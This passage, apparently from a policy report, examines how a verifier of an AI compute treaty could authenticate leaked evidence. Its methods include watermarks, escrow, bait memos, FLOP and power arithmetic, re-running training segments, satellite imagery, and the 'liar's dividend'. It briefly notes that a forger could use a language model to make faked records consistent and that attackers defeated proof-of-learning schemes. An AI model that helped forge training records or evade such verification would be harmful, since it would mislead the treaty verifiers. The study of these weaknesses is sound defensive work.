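A verifier wants to confirm that a leak is genuine without the accused party learning who sent it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, can partly solve this problem. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses one to prove that a watermark's owner has checked a text correctly, while keeping the key secret. The owner publishes a commitment to the key in advance, so it cannot later deny a mark by running the check with a different key. For a 2,000-token text, preparing the proof took about 30 seconds with the green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID's text version.

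This would stop an accused developer from lying about the result, but it would not keep the leaker's identity secret, because the developer has to see the text to run the check and can then look up who received that copy. The developer could also refuse to run the check. Someone else therefore has to hold what the check requires.

The developer could split its register in two. An independent body would hold the original texts and the list of codes issued for them, and the developer would keep the list that links codes to employees. The body could confirm that a leaked memo carries an issued code without knowing which employee received it. The developer would never see the leaked copy. The body could also compare the allegation with the original text.

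The accused party might respond that the body forged the memo, since the body has every valid code. One remedy is to separate the power to check a mark from the power to create one, as both *DHMark* and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) advocate. In *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024), the issuer creates marks with its own secret key and the public keys of the detectors it chooses. A treaty could adapt this to memos and name one detector from each side. Both schemes are for model-generated text, however, so fitting them to a memo that a person has already written would take further work.

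Escrow also shares the main weakness of a committed log, since a violator could leave a secret project's memos out of it.

Marks can instead identify a group. When EU governments set up reading rooms for the TTIP drafts, every document had to carry the words "READING ROOM ONLY" and the name of the member state, according to the Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015). The mark could link a leak to a country but not to a person, though the rooms also kept logbooks of who had read what and when. If officials traced a leak to a state, that state had to look for the source and could lose access to the documents.

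The groups have to stay the same from one document to the next. If a developer divides 1,000 employees into ten groups of 100, a leaked memo leaves 100 suspects. If the developer forms new groups at random for every memo, a second leak by the same person leaves the leaker and about ten others, and a third leaves the leaker and about one other. With fixed groups there are still 100 suspects after each leak, although door records or email could narrow them down, as they did in the Winner case.

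A verifier could also read a leak without taking a copy, as people did with the TTIP drafts. Visitors to the TTIP reading rooms had to hand in their phones, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016) reports that members of parliament could take notes only in pencil. In the secured office that Baker and colleagues propose, an inspector could examine an employee's document, write down the conclusion and leave the document with its owner. The accused party would then have no copy to obtain. However, other governments would have to trust the inspector, and nobody could run a better test on the document later.

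Committed hashes can authenticate a leak without exposing the leaker if everyone receives the same text, because a match then identifies only the record. If each copy is marked individually and the developer logs only the master version, no marked copy will match. If the developer logs each copy separately, the matching hash identifies the recipient. A treaty that requires logs should therefore require the developer either to issue logged records without individual marks or to log the unmarked content in a form that the verifier can recover from any copy.

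### Marked documents as bait

A valid mark shows that the developer issued a document, but the developer may have invented its contents to catch a leaker. Investigators call this a canary trap, and it has legitimate uses. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that, in a test that ran until November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique fake secrets, and that attackers used some of the secrets at three providers.

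Suppose a developer suspects that one of 50 engineers is talking to the verifier. It sends each of them a memo about an undeclared training run that never took place, and each copy gives a different number of chips. If the verifier's inspection request includes one of those numbers, the developer knows who talked. The memo would pass every test of authenticity, but the inspectors would find nothing. This would discredit later leaks, just as a false record planted in a committed log would. Other engineers would also become less willing to report a real violation.

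The verifier can keep such details out of its request and look for a second source before it acts. But asking another employee about the memo is risky, as The Intercept points out, because that person may mention the question to a colleague. Records from outside the developer, such as electricity data, are safer to consult.

A ban on false records, like the one suggested for committed logs, could cover only documents about things the treaty regulates. Developers could still set traps for leakers with invented product plans, which would not send inspectors to a data centre. A more permissive rule would let a developer plant false evidence of a violation if it first gave the verifier a hash of the document, labelled as bait. An innocent developer could then prove that a leaked memo was bait. But a violator could register its real memos as bait and disown any that leaked, so the verifier would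 need the right to inspect anyway.

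## Checking alleged training records against physics, cost and scaling laws

Even if a bait memo passes every test of authenticity, it must describe a possible training run to be credible. Training a large model takes a predictable amount of computation, which requires chips, electricity and money. A verifier can therefore check a leaked training configuration with simple arithmetic, without the developer's help.

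### Two counts of the same computation

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate training computation. The first starts from the model. For each token, the software runs the model forwards to predict the next token, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about 4 more. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so with N parameters and D training tokens it needs about

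C = 6 × N × D.

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that the run achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. European Commission guidelines accept either method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

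The two results should agree, as they do for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is genuine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the rate Meta measured on 16,384 H100 chips, that much computation would take about 67 days, which is consistent with the paper's description of a 54-day period within the run. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count that is only about 6% higher than the simple formula's result.

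Suppose a leaked file describes a dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens with 16,000 H100s in 40 days. Training it would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. Over 40 days, 16,000 of them can supply at most 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run is impossible at that precision. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 132 days and 51 million chip-hours.

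The file's defenders might reply that the run used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak rate. The run would then be possible, but it would need 66% utilisation. Meta achieved 38% to 43%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for a much smaller run on H100s. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of existing models on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Its totals imply an average of 65%, though that estimate relies partly on measurements from a smaller model. Utilisation of 66% is therefore suspicious for a run on 16,000 chips, but it does not prove forgery.

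### Other traces of the run

The same run should leave consistent traces elsewhere in the leak. The table compares the 40 days in the file with the 132 days the run would need at 40% utilisation.

| | 40 days | 132 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 15 million | 51 million |
| Electricity for the chips alone | 11 GWh | 35 GWh |
| Rental at €2 per chip-hour | €31 million | €101 million |
| Interruptions at Meta's rate | 345 | 1,140 |

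The electricity figures assume 700 watts per chip, the H100's rated maximum, and leave out cooling and networking. The rental price comes from *EngGPT2* (2026), which assumed €2 an hour for the older A100 chip. Prices vary with the chip, date and contract, so a verifier should look for quotes from the period when the alleged run took place. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, so it would be odd for the log of a long run to show none.

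An electricity bill will never exactly match the energy estimated for a training run. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, allows for errors of 30% in the FLOP and 20% in the hardware, running time and data-centre overheads. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 36%. A bill 20% below the estimate is therefore little evidence against the records, but 11 GWh is far too little for a run that needs 35 GWh.

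The log's time-stamps offer another check. Training proceeds in steps, and for most of Llama 3's training each step processed 16 million tokens. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens require 1.875 million steps. Finishing in 40 days would allow about 1.8 seconds per step, but the chips would need 2.4 seconds even at their peak rate.

Some numbers in a training record have to match exactly. One of Llama 3's configurations splits each layer across 8 chips, divides the layers into 16 stages and runs 128 copies in parallel. Multiplying these numbers gives 16,384, the number of chips. The number and dimensions of the layers in the Llama 3 paper also imply about 406 billion parameters. A careless forger can easily report numbers that don't multiply correctly.

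File sizes follow from the parameter count too. At two bytes per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, so a leaked model file of 200 gigabytes could only be a compressed copy. A checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, is larger because it includes running averages for every parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter, a common figure, the checkpoint takes up 4.8 terabytes, or 300 megabytes for each of the 16,000 chips. That is within the range for Llama 3, whose checkpoints took up between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per chip.

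Invoices should list hardware in the right proportions. Meta put eight chips in each server and two servers in each rack, with one switch per rack. At those ratios, 16,000 chips need 2,000 servers, 1,000 racks and 1,000 rack switches, plus spares. The deliveries should predate the training. Staffing is a weaker check. Large models have hundreds of contributors, but Meta's run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, so a duty roster with few names isn't suspicious.

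Genuine records also contain mistakes. The Llama 3 paper attributes 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty chips and gives the share as 30.1%, but the correct figure is 35%. It also mentions a batch of "8M sequences of 8,192 tokens", where Meta presumably meant 8 million tokens. A verifier that rejected every document with a wrong number would have rejected this paper. An impossible total is more serious than a wrong percentage, but it could still result from an honest employee typing 40 days instead of 140.

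### Loss curves

Training logs usually record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula, now known as the Chinchilla law, to the results of many training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second shrinks with more parameters, and the third with more training tokens. For 400 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 1.92 after 1 trillion tokens, 1.83 after 10 trillion and 1.81 after 30 trillion. A log in which the loss fell as much in the last week as in the first would therefore be suspicious.

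The exact level of the loss is less informative, because the scaling law's constants depend on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The law also describes the final loss of complete runs, so losses from the middle of a run may differ somewhat from its predictions. A verifier would do better to fit a law to smaller runs by the same developer, if the leak includes any. Meta fitted a law to its own runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and used it to calculate that the best model for its compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens.

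Even then, the verifier should allow a wide margin. The constants printed in Meta's paper give only about 10.5 trillion tokens for the same budget, probably because the paper shows each constant to just two digits.

The ratio of tokens to parameters rules out almost no alleged training runs, because it varies so widely among real models. The forged file has 75 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 had about 39, and Qwen3-1.7B, a small model listed in *ÜberWeb* (2026), had about 21,000.

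### Sparse models, reinforcement learning and better algorithms

Many current models are sparse: they use only some of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count in the formula. *ÜberWeb* lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens. If the leaked file gives 400 billion parameters but not the number of active ones, it is consistent with several compute figures.

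| Reading of the file | FLOP needed | Utilisation needed to finish in 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 7.2 × 10^25 | 132% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 7.2 × 10^25 | 66% |
| 100 billion active, 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^25 | 33% |
| 13 billion active, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4% |

The run is impossible under the first reading and unremarkable under the third. Under the fourth, the chips would have finished in just over four days at 40% utilisation, so the verifier should ask what else the chips were used for in the remaining time. Under all four readings, the run exceeds the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

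Reinforcement learning adds computation that the simple formula omits. The model generates answers and then learns from how well they score. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes 6. If the model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, the total is 26 FLOP per active parameter for each token learned from, more than four times what the formula gives.

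Utilisation also varies more in these stages. *EngGPT2* attributes low utilisation after the main training to token-by-token generation, small batches and frequent synchronisation, but *Thomson* reports 56% in one stage of reinforcement learning and 85% in training on long sequences. *Thomson*'s estimate for the larger model is 2.2 times what it would have been if utilisation were assumed to be 30% throughout.

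An internal log and an official declaration could also give different totals for the same run without either being false, because they may count different things. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which Erben and colleagues' criterion would leave out.

Better algorithms can let a developer reach a lower loss with the same computation, though they cannot make a chip exceed its peak rate. A log with a surprisingly low loss could therefore be either a forgery or the record of a real discovery. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of some major innovations depends on the scale of training, so a curve fitted to small runs may not predict their effect on a large one.

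### What consistency is worth

A forger can have a capable language model do all the calculations above and correct the file before anyone sees it. Consistency checks therefore filter out careless fakes but cannot prove that a record is true.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three statistical detectors could spot fabricated records of the statistics that training produces at each step. To make the fabricated records, the researchers trained small networks part of the way and filled in the rest with repeated genuine statistics and some added noise. Given one fabricated and one honest record, the detectors rated the fabricated one as more anomalous at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the detectors easily caught other kinds of tampering. An outsider might have no genuine statistics to copy, so the experiment is closest to the case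 of an insider who extends a real record.

Suppose 95% of genuine configurations and 90% of forged ones pass the consistency checks. If a leak is as likely to be forged as genuine, passing raises the probability that it is genuine only from 50% to 51%. Failing lowers it to 33%. Passing several such checks provides little more evidence than passing one, because the results are not independent.

### Facts outside the document

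The most useful evidence comes from records that the leaker does not control, such as chip deliveries, grid connections and bank payments. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. A verifier with a register of chip deliveries could check whether the developer had received 16,000 H100s before the alleged run. The chips alone would need an 11-megawatt grid connection. A rental bill of €101 million would leave bank records, and Scher lists financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring among the ways to find covert projects.

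A match between an alleged training record and outside data is valuable only if a forger could not have looked up that data. Developers often announce their large data centres, so a forger can easily give the right number of chips for a known site. A forger can also use old weather data to fake the effects of heat, such as the 1% to 2% midday slowdown that Meta noticed in its chips.

Power drops are a better test. When a large training job stops, thousands of chips cut their power use at once, and Meta reports swings of tens of megawatts across a data centre. The interruptions in a genuine log should therefore coincide with sudden drops in the site's electricity use. Suppose the meter records ten such drops a day and the verifier accepts any interruption logged within one minute of a drop. An invented interruption time would then match by chance about 1.4% of the time, and three independently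 invented times would all match less than three times in a million.

Such a match would be strong evidence, although a forger who had hacked the grid operator could also produce it. A mismatch would be weaker evidence of forgery, because batteries can smooth out a site's demand and an accused state may control the grid operator. If the state withholds the data, satellite images may still help estimate the site's capacity. Baker and colleagues also list predicting a workload's best utilisation and power signature as an open research problem.

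### Re-running part of the training

Checkpoints are much harder to fake than logs. If a leaker supplies two consecutive checkpoints, along with the code, settings and training data used between them, the verifier can continue training from the first and check whether the result matches the second. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme of this kind in which a verifier re-runs only selected segments of training.

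Nguyen and colleagues measure the error by dividing the distance between the re-run weights and the claimed weights by the distance the weights moved in the re-run. An honest segment gives a result near 0. A forger who presents the first checkpoint again as the second gets a result of 1.

The result is rarely exactly 0 because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *OVIG* therefore sets its tolerance by replaying honest training on a range of chips. With fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest cases.

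If someone fabricated a share s of a record and the verifier re-runs k segments chosen at random, the probability of catching the fabrication is about

1 − (1 − s)^k.

When a tenth of the record is fabricated, checking 10 segments gives a 65% chance of including a fabricated one, and checking 29 gives a 95% chance. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with 10 segments, re-running caught between 51% and 69% of such records, depending on the type of network, and every record that was half fabricated. The formula assumes that the forger could not predict which segments the verifier would choose, so the verifier should choose only after receiving the whole record. If a leaker copied only two checkpoints, the verifier has no choice of segments.

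Repeating a thousandth of the 400-billion-parameter training run would take 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about four days on 512 H100s at 40% utilisation. The verifier's own test would need approval under the draft treaty. The larger obstacle is obtaining the files, because few employees could copy that much data unnoticed. Each checkpoint takes up about 4.8 terabytes, and a thousandth of the training data is 30 billion tokens, or roughly 120 gigabytes of English text.

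A successful re-run shows that somebody carried out that piece of training, but not who did it, where, or how long the whole run lasted. The verifier should also compare the checkpoint with openly released models, because anyone with enough chips can train one of those a little further. If it matches none, a forger must have trained a large model or found a shortcut like those already used to defeat proof-of-learning. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to deceive a verifier during a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

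### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the related problem of how a developer can prove which data produced a model. The developer gives its data, code, settings and checkpoints to a verifier, who applies three kinds of test.

One test uses the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just seen. The verifier calculates a memorisation score by subtracting the model's loss on a training passage from its average loss on passages kept out of training. Suppose the held-out loss is 3.10 at two consecutive checkpoints, while the loss on the passage falls from 3.08 to 2.95. The score rises from 0.02 to 0.15, which suggests that the model saw the passage between the two checkpoints. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this test detected fake checkpoints made by averaging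 real ones.

In the second test, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order of the data, so any change to the data changes both. This makes it hard to invent a second dataset afterwards that would lead to the same model. The third test re-runs suspicious segments of the training. Choi and colleagues estimate that the first two tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Re-running segments takes additional compute.

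The memorisation test could also help check a leak that contains only a few checkpoints and some confidential training passages, because it needs neither the full dataset nor a re-run of the training. Memorisation fades as training continues, so the checkpoints must have been saved soon after the model saw the passages.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect small additions to the data and does not cover reinforcement learning. The memorisation test cannot reveal secret data because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. Liu and Sharma (2026) later confirmed in *Training Witnesses* that the statistical test did not reliably detect added data. *OVIG* tested this method, proof-of-learning and a third scheme against an attacker who altered selected predictions while leaving general performance almost unchanged. The attacker got past each of them in at least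 one setting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates proof-of-learning and proof-of-training as needing research and development.

Liu and Sharma's own system signs a record of every training step and re-runs some steps at random. In a model with 100 million parameters, checking 1% of steps detected nearly all data changes large enough to matter. In speed tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. It is secure only if the developer can't tamper with a concealed program on its own machines, which is a bold assumption if the developer is a state.

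Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that assumption, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Both approaches also require the developer to set up the system before training starts, which a developer hiding a run would not do.

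## Satellite images and independent acquisition

A developer that trains a large model in secret needs a building for the chips, and a satellite can photograph that building without the accused state's consent. A leaker who reports a hidden data centre may therefore attach a satellite picture. The analyst Brady Africk points out in DW's *Fact check* (2026) that people wrongly assume such pictures are hard to fake because taking one is difficult. The site's coordinates are more useful to a verifier than the leaker's picture, because the verifier can use them to get its own.

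### Making and altering a view from above

In *Deep fake geography* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues turned street maps into fake satellite images using two neural networks, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. After training on Beijing, the system produced an image of Tacoma, Washington, that combined the city's own road network with buildings like Beijing's. Those buildings were taller and cast long shadows, but a casual viewer might have blamed the dark image on poor quality, according to the University of Washington (2021). The researchers tried to detect fakes from their colours and fine patterns.

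A forger can now alter part of a real satellite picture instead of inventing a whole city. The test collection that Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) built in *GDD* also includes real pictures with small alterations. Some contain an object copied from elsewhere in the same picture or from another one, and in others a model has redrawn a chosen area. A false picture of a data centre could be genuine except for one building.

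Arndt and colleagues tested five detectors on wholly synthetic pictures. Four of them judged 94% to 99% of pictures correctly when the generators and the sources of real pictures were the same as in training, but only 69% to 82% when the generators and sources were both new. In the second test, one of the four, Co-Spy, flagged 46% of the real pictures as fake. If a picture is initially as likely to be forged as genuine, a flag from Co-Spy raises the probability of forgery only to 64%. The most accurate detector flagged 7% of real pictures and missed 28% of fakes, so the probability of forgery is 91% after a flag and 23% after a clean result.

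Finding a small alteration is a separate task. A program called TruFor scored 0.80 out of a possible 1 at marking altered pixels after training on the same kinds of edits, but only 0.27 after training on a different collection. Objects copied within one picture were among the hardest to find, presumably because they have the same texture and lighting as their surroundings.

### Fakes from the Iran war

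The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026, produced many fake satellite pictures. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone destroyed it. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth picture of an American naval base in Bahrain from February 2025, and the "after" picture was an altered version of it. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that a row of cars stood in identical positions in both. The altered picture contained extra buildings and Google's hidden watermark, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

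Other fakes had cruder flaws. One purported to show that jets had bombed aircraft painted on the ground in Iran, but the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. A picture of a burning refinery in Qatar was a real view of oil tanks with several smoke plumes added, all at almost the same stage. It came from an account on X that impersonated MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images and does not publish on X. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* explains that a picture of a destroyed American base in Kuwait matched none of the real bases there.

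Chopra notes that fake satellite pictures had also appeared after the four-day war between India and Pakistan in 2025. During an attack on the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that pictures of a burning terminal were false.

A forged picture can still illustrate a real event. Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine pictures from Planet Labs and Airbus showed the damage. A verifier that exposes a forged picture of a data centre should therefore still photograph the site.

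### From coordinates to a new picture

The verifier first needs the coordinates, the date and time, and the name of the satellite's operator. It should find the operator's contact details itself, since any the leaker provides could lead to an impostor. Coordinates are safer for a leaker to send than most evidence, because builders, suppliers and neighbours also know where a large building stands.

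The next step is to search other operators' archives. Planet Labs photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free pictures at ten metres per pixel. These are too coarse to show a cooling fan, but a data centre of 100,000 square metres would fill about 1,000 pixels. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A real one should appear in many older pictures, first as cleared land and later as foundations and roofs. A forger who can add a finished building to one picture would find it hard to add its construction to several operators' archives.

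Iran released satellite images of damage to American bases, which it had an obvious interest in showing. To check them, *Washington Post* reporters laid them over archived images, using the latest available high-resolution ones from Planet and coarser European ones. They concluded that Iran's images were probably genuine. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the reporters eventually counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

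Shadows can contradict the stated date. On level ground, the length of a shadow is

height / tan(elevation of the sun).

At Horinger in northern China, the sun never rises above about 26° on the shortest day of the year, so a 20-metre building casts a shadow of at least 41 metres. If a picture dated to that day shows the building with a 20-metre shadow, either the date or the building is false. Published orbital data show whether the named satellite could have photographed the site at the stated time, and weather satellite images show whether clouds covered it, but a careful forger can look all of this up.

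The verifier should then order a new picture from an operator that the accuser does not control. Epoch AI orders pictures from Vantor and Airbus through a reseller, according to its *Methodology*. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. As with requests for logged records, also ordering pictures of a few unrelated sites would hide which site interests the verifier.

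Unlike most of the earlier checks, this one can provide strong evidence that an allegation is false. Suppose that a report has a 50% chance of being genuine, and that 95% of genuine reports and 1% of invented ones give the location of a visible data centre. If the new image shows an empty field, the probability that the report is genuine falls to 5%. If it shows a data centre, the probability rises to 99%. But finding the building is no evidence for the rest of the story if a forger could have taken the coordinates from a public directory.

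### Radar and heat

Radar satellites send out their own signal and measure the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. The investigative group Bellingcat used free radar data from the European Sentinel-1 satellite to find war damage across Iran and the Gulf. A verifier could use the same data to check whether a building went up during a cloudy season, though radar images are harder to interpret than photographs.

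Thermal sensors could help distinguish a working data centre from an empty shell. The satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from roofs, chillers and substations to be visible, but lists this as a subject for future research. The method would make it more expensive to stage a fake data centre, since a forger would also have to imitate the heat of thousands of working chips.

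### Estimating the capacity of a data centre

Overhead images can reveal false statements by developers. Khazna, which is building a data centre in Ajman, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In Memphis, an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

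Estimating computing capacity takes several more steps. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's site at Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. AI chips produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. To estimate the power available to the computers, Epoch AI's model estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and size, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for other sources of heat.

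At Horinger, four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing. Others nearby looked almost the same but had few cooling towers, so they probably did not hold powerful AI chips. Vapour above a tower suggested that one building was running. Some fans also had coloured "ghosts" in the pictures because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments while the blades turn.

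Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts three of the four buildings as operational and puts their computing power at 170 megawatts. That figure also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, based on a report about the area. Satellite images don't show how many racks are in use or which chips they hold. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales and estimated the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

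| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in operation | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |

The figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which also draws on company disclosures and drone images. The site has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity but less than six times its power, because its Nvidia chips do more work per watt. If Horinger secretly held chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its buildings might look the same from above, but its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the published range.

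The cooling model is uncertain too. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that actual capacity could be twice or half the estimate, though Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. It adjusted the model using some of the same data it uses to measure the errors, so the model may be less accurate at unfamiliar sites. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

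Even a wide range is precise enough to answer some treaty questions. At 40% utilisation, 36,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under a day, so the verifier could tell that Horinger required monitoring without knowing whether it had 36,000 or 141,000 of them.

### What stays out of sight

Even if a building could be used to break the limit, a satellite image of its roof cannot show whether anyone has done so, because it cannot show which model the chips are training or whether they are training one at all. The image may not even show who is using the chips, since three companies share Colossus 2.

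Small sites are harder to find. About 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation. The chips would draw only 0.7 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. The Federation of American Scientists' methods are meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and it doubts that analysts can reliably find even those without knowing roughly where to look. Some large Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside. An underground site or a group of small ones could be even harder to recognise.

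Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, so a site's absence from a public database is weak evidence that the site is secret. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification because the images are less robust. The images are most useful when an insider has already said where to look.

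### Who can withhold the pictures

A verifier also needs a satellite operator willing to sell it images. On 6 March 2026, Planet Labs began delaying new images of parts of the Middle East by four days, and soon extended the delay to two weeks. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the American government had asked all providers to do so, but Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

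American licences also allow the government to order companies to withhold images on national security grounds. It has never formally used this power, but it has other ways to restrict supply. In 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

During the blackout, journalists bought pictures from European, South American and Asian operators, but a Chinese official might not regard a European or South Korean company as independent of Washington. As with the certificate authorities for signed cameras, the verifier could use one operator from each side and order the same view from both. Sanctions could hinder this. In May 2026 the United States imposed them on three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for supplying satellite imagery to Iran. A treaty could exempt the verifier from such restrictions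 and guarantee it access to pictures from both sides' operators.

A two-week delay matters little for a building that took two years to construct, but much more if the leaker says that lorries are removing servers today. Free satellite pictures are too coarse to identify the cargo, and high-resolution satellites may not have photographed the site that day. If the leaker has the only picture, a newly ordered image can show the site only as it is now. The verifier can look for lasting changes, such as missing cooling units, but may need an on-site inspection to find out whether the servers are gone.

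## Denying genuine leaks by calling them fake

Eric Eiswert, the school principal near Baltimore, immediately said that the recording of his voice was fake, and he was right. A government whose genuine files have leaked can also claim they are fake. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) called the advantage it gains by doing so the "liar's dividend".

Chesney and Citron argue that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. As people learn that machines can convincingly fake video and audio, they doubt genuine recordings more readily, and a guilty person's denial becomes more believable. This benefit to liars, which Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend," therefore grows as campaigns succeed in warning the public about fakes. They also expect people to use this doubt selectively, to dismiss evidence they dislike.

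The tactic is older than generative AI. Defendants in computer-crime cases have long claimed that malware or another person put the files on their machines. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an extension of that defence.

A denial can also help the guilty without convincing anyone. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) points out that authenticating a file may require the original, the device, laboratory analysis and expert witnesses, whereas anyone can say that it might be fake. The dispute can delay the proceedings even if the court eventually accepts the file. A delay of a few weeks may give a treaty violator enough time to finish a training run or move the chips.

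### Experiments with politicians' denials

The main evidence comes from five survey experiments in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of a politician making an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the story false, in words the researchers wrote. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

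Among participants who read the report as text, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. Among participants who watched a video, the effect was significant in only one of four tests, in November 2022, when the denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

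These results are bad news for a treaty verifier, since most insider evidence is text. But they don't show that AI has made lying more effective. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation worked only 0.06 standard deviations better than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence on belief is also mixed. Compared with silence, the denials clearly reduced belief in the story only in the fifth experiment, which asked a more precise question. The share who believed that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35% in that experiment. The same researchers found in a separate experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

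Video may since have become easier to deny. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants a genuine video, then compared the effects of a false deepfake claim with those of an apology. According to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, participants rated the politician who denied the video as more competent and credible than the one who apologised, and were more likely to think the video had been manipulated after a denial. The comparison favours denial, because an apology confirms that the video is real. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

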